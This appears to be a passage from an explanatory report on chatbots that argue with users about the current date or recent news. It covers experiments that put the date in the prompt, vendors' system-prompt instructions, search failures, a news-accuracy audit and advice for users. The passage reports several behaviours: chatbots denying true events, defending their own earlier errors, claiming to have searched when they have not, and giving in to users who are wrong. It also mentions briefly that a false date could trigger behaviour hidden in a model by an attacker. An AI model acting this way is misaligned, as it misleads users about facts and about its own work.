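A chatbot that has the date right is unlikely to argue about it, so most remedies are meant to prevent the mistake rather than change how the model responds to correction. Operators can put the date in the system prompt, give the model a search tool, or train it to answer more carefully about the recent past.

### Putting the date in the prompt

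A date in the system prompt takes almost no effort to add and works immediately. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The added date changed the year the model gave when asked (the declared year) far more easily than the year at which its verbs changed tense (the implied year).

A version fine-tuned with a date in its system prompt named the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for an ordinary version. Its average error was less than six months, compared with almost seven years. Although the training prompts always gave the year as 2023, the model had evidently learned to use whatever year the prompt stated.

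The implied year hardly moved. The fine-tuned version changed tense at the stated year for only about six of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 (1.7 per cent), and the change always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model answered 2058 but changed tense at 2030. This result probably makes the remedy look worse than it is in practice, because most of the test years were decades away from the training data, and operators usually need to move a model forward by only a year or two. A prompt that gave 2029 did produce an implied year of 2029, but one that gave 2041 produced 2024, so the effect is erratic.

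The same test gave uneven results on other open models:

| Model | Named the stated year | Changed tense at the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
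| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The three larger Qwen models always named the stated year, but the largest Gemma did so about as rarely as the smallest. Gemma may ignore the date less often than its low scores suggest, because the researchers average a model's answers to ten questions and round the result, so one stray answer can turn a success into a failure.

Developers can also fine-tune the model itself. Training OLMo2-1B on text with shifted years reliably moved its declared year to the target, but moved its implied year less reliably. The implied year matched a target of 2029, reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, and stayed at 2022 for a target of 2223.

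Weight editing, which alters selected numbers inside a model, could change either year but not both. An edit aimed at the declared year produced all eight target years but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, while the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. None of these methods adds news to a model, so one edited to give the year as 2026 still has no information about what happened that year.

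### What the companies tell their models

The published instructions usually give the model its training cutoff as well as today's date, so it can work out how much time has passed since then. If the model is given only today's date, it has to estimate the cutoff, and most models get it wrong.

Anthropic gives the fullest instructions. The version of its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) dated 9 November gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a slot for the current date and time. Claude should answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks about a current officeholder, Claude should give the latest name it has, note that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. It "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after the cutoff that it can't check. Under these rules, a model that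 remembered Eric Adams as mayor of New York would still have given Abe Gurko that name, but it would have added that the city might have a new mayor by now.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains almost the same passage, with a cutoff of June 2026 and an added instruction for Claude to say it doesn't know a name or figure when it would otherwise be guessing. In a separate passage on users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid speculating about anyone's motivations unless a user requests it. A model that followed this rule would not accuse a user of playing a trick, though Anthropic did not write it for arguments about the date.

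Instructions like these don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. Anthropic has also had to add notices about particular facts, such as who the president was. An operator can write such notices only for events it knows about and expects users to ask about.

Google leaves more to developers. According to a copy of its advice on the website Tabbit, the line "Remember it is 2026 this year" is part of an instruction for Gemini to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. This should stop Gemini from looking up last year's news, but the instruction doesn't cover how to treat a user who disagrees about the date. The year is also fixed text, given as 2025 in earlier copies of the advice, so any developer who doesn't update the current line will give Gemini the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

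Another recommendation, from Google Cloud, is to have Gemini confirm that it can do something before it tries. In Google's example, Gemini should write "No Info" and stop if it can't verify that it has access to the home page of the *New York Times*. This instruction might have helped when Gemini 2.5 told a user that the newspaper's website confirmed a date in June 2024, but it still depends on the model reporting its own abilities correctly.

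OpenAI itself adds a date to some requests, even when they come from other companies' software. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, describes sending GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API. The model gave the correct date, 15 August 2025, and did so again when he added his own system prompt. A programmer reproduced the hidden text in *TO OPENAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The text also included a knowledge cutoff of October 2024.

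In an earlier thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on behalf of OpenAI explains that the company had begun adding the cutoff for its small model GPT-4o mini because, without it, the model was more likely to make mistakes about events from the last year. OpenAI could have asked developers to add the cutoff themselves, but it would have had to hope that they all read the documentation.

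Some developers objected because they need to control the date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes one who was testing a scheduling program with saved search results, so the model had to treat a fixed day as today. The developer told several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 did so, but the older GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February and rated its confidence as high.

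Another developer found that OpenAI's search tool adds a date in Coordinated Universal Time, which overrides the local date. The model therefore uses tomorrow's date when it is evening in the Americas, according to *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. An error of one day rarely causes an argument about the news, but it can lead to a booking for the wrong day.

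### Getting the model to search

A prompt can give a chatbot the date, but the chatbot has to search to find recent news. Most chatbots now have a search tool, but getting them to use it is difficult. After Nicolás Maduro was captured on 3 January 2026, ChatGPT denied it, then gave the right answer two days later. CJR attributed the denial to a bad decision about when to search, because two days was probably too soon for OpenAI to have retrained ChatGPT.

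Searching every time would be slow and expensive, so an automated system decides which questions need a search, based on their wording and context. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity attributed its own error to a false alarm about fraud, which suggests that questions about astonishing events, which most need checking, can get the least because they look suspicious.

CJR and Wired disagree about who is responsible for the wrong answers. Wired called them "expected behavior" for models with an old cutoff and advised users to remember this. CJR replies that a company which advertises up-to-date answers has sold a defective product if the product fails to search on a simple question about the news. CJR's criticism fits Perplexity best, since it promises web content "in real time". OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will choose to search" depending on the question,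 but on 3 January ChatGPT didn't search when it should have.

A user's objection would be a sensible trigger for a search. Most conversations contain no dispute about a recent event, so this should add few searches, and the model would check before it had repeated its error several times.

When chatbots do search, they usually answer questions about the news correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day the researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services and put them to every chatbot. Of the 12,600 answers, 88 per cent were correct. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 per cent, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0 and Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7. Accuracy was about 16 or 17 percentage points lower in a separate check where the chatbots had to write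 their own answers.

Gemini 3 Pro's score is striking because Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, thirteen months before the test. In February 2026, the month of the test, Jeff Kaufman found reasoning traces in which the model called current news simulated. The audit scored only answers, so it can't show whether Gemini believed the articles it used. It does show that a model prone to this kind of doubt can still answer correctly when it uses search.

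Most of the errors came from the search. In 38.8 per cent of them the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7 per cent it answered from an article on the same topic with different facts. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3 per cent, while the other five services averaged between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, one model answered 10 per cent from an English-language website, although the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7 per cent. A failed search could also make a date dispute worse if the model takes the lack of results as proof that an event never happened.

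The wording of the question mattered even more. Over four days, the researchers altered questions from the US and Canadian service so that each contained one false detail, such as a wrong attribution. The four models they tested had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions:

| Model | Pointed out the false detail | Answered correctly despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
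| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Not given | 19% |

Stanford HAI reports that Grok often found the right facts without noticing anything wrong with the question. Gemini and Claude noticed such problems more often but gave fewer correct answers. A chatbot can therefore notice a problem and still give the wrong answer.

These questions contained false details, whereas the users in the date disputes were telling the truth. Together, the audit and Wired's test suggest that chatbots with search can both deny a real invasion and accept an invented detail. More searching will help with the first mistake, but to avoid the second, the model must also compare what it finds with what the user said.

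### How a model should reply

When asked about surprising news, a chatbot should say where its knowledge ends, allow that things may have changed since, check if possible, and then answer. When Wired asked about Venezuela, ChatGPT could have replied, "My training data ends in September 2024, over a year ago, so I wouldn't know about this. I'll look it up." After searching, it could have described the capture and named its sources. Without a search tool, it could have said that Maduro was president when its training data ended, and that it could not confirm or rule out his capture. Claude's reply to Wired came close to this.

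The model should check before it answers because it tends to defend claims it has already made. A reply that begins "I'll look it up" makes no claim for the model to defend if the search shows that the user is right.

Stating the cutoff also changes the most likely explanation for the disagreement. Once a model has written that it is missing a year of news, it can attribute an unfamiliar event to that gap, and has less reason to conclude that the user is confused or lying. When Gemini 2.5 listed explanations for the date in a programmer's script, it left out the possibility that its own information was out of date.

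The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

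Developers can probably teach such replies, though no company appears to have published a test of how often its models give them in a date dispute. In Google DeepMind's experiment, replacing the sample answers that involved dates removed Gemini's doubt about the year, but deleting them did not. So developers may have to write good examples of accepting a surprising date.

The examples would also need to include false claims. If every surprising claim in the training were true, the model could learn to agree with users. A better set would mix real and invented events and let the model search in only some cases. It would reward the model for reaching the conclusion that the evidence supports, and for leaving the question open when it can't search. Training only for firmness could make the model reject good corrections along with bad ones, as happened in earlier experiments on resisting pressure.

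### The cost of believing users

A model that accepts any date or event is easy to mislead. The version of OLMo2-1B that followed its prompt best would accept 1900 or 2250 as the current year. Someone could use a false date to get an expired discount, make a program skip a deadline, or trigger behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model.

Whether this risk justifies refusing to believe users depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 98 of every 100 users who correct a chatbot about the year are right. (The number is invented, but people rarely get the year wrong.) A chatbot that always believes them makes two mistakes, and one that never does makes 98. Refusal is better only if wrongly believing a user does more than 49 times as much harm as wrongly contradicting one. That is very unlikely for a question about cinema times, but it could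 be true when the date determines whether a payment goes through.

Claims about events need more caution than claims about the year, because people pass on false stories far more often than they mistake the year. The chatbot can still accept a claim provisionally. It can use the user's date for the rest of the conversation and say that it is doing so, report what it last knew, and check before doing anything hard to undo. This does little damage if the user is lying, and it avoids insulting a user who is telling the truth.

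Instructions to trust the context also have a drawback. For work with invented or unusual material, Google Cloud suggests telling Gemini to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth and not to use its own knowledge or common sense. This should stop the model from rejecting a real news report because of its date, but it would also make the model accept a forged one. The instruction therefore suits cases where the operator has chosen the documents, but not a public chatbot where anyone can paste in an article.

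Operators can reduce the risk by giving the model dates from a source that users can't alter, such as the server's clock, and by telling it which source to follow when dates conflict. In the two disputes on OpenAI's forum, the model had one date from the developer and another from OpenAI, and it followed the one the developer didn't want.

### What a user can do in a dispute

The best first step is to turn on web search, or to tell the chatbot to use it. Search ended Andrej Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, and a reader of Gurko's essay got ChatGPT to name the right mayor by asking for the latest information. Unlike another screenshot from the user, a result the model finds itself doesn't depend on the user's honesty. The user should ask for links and open one or two, because a chatbot can claim to have searched when it hasn't.

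If the chatbot still disputes the fact, starting a new conversation usually works better than arguing further. The model's earlier answers are no longer in the context, so it no longer tends to defend them. Any corrections it had accepted are gone too, which may be why ChatGPT went back to denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor. The first message should therefore include today's date and a request to search before answering.

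Asking a plain question also helps, such as "Who is the mayor of New York today? Please search." It contains no surprising claim for the model to explain away and no mistaken details that could lead it to the wrong answer, as the false details did in the audit. Naming the month can help even without search if the event happened shortly before the training cutoff, because a model that has learned the names of both the old and new officeholders may give the newer one when the question includes a date.

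Sometimes the user doesn't need the chatbot to agree. Gurko wanted an edited article, and Alice Blair got useful edits from Gemini even though it treated her newsletter as fiction in its reasoning trace. A user in this position can ask the chatbot to assume the facts in the text are correct and edit only the style, then check that it hasn't changed any names or dates.

Search won't help with errors unrelated to the date, such as a miscount of the letters in "seventeen". The user can switch from voice to text, choose a stronger model if the app offers one, and ask the chatbot to number each letter before giving a total. Longer replies led small open models to correct more of their mistakes in Lee's experiment, and numbering the letters lets the user check each step of the count.

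Anyone who only wants to know whether something happened can check a news site and stop arguing with the chatbot. Getting the chatbot to give in adds no evidence, because many models also give in to users who are wrong.
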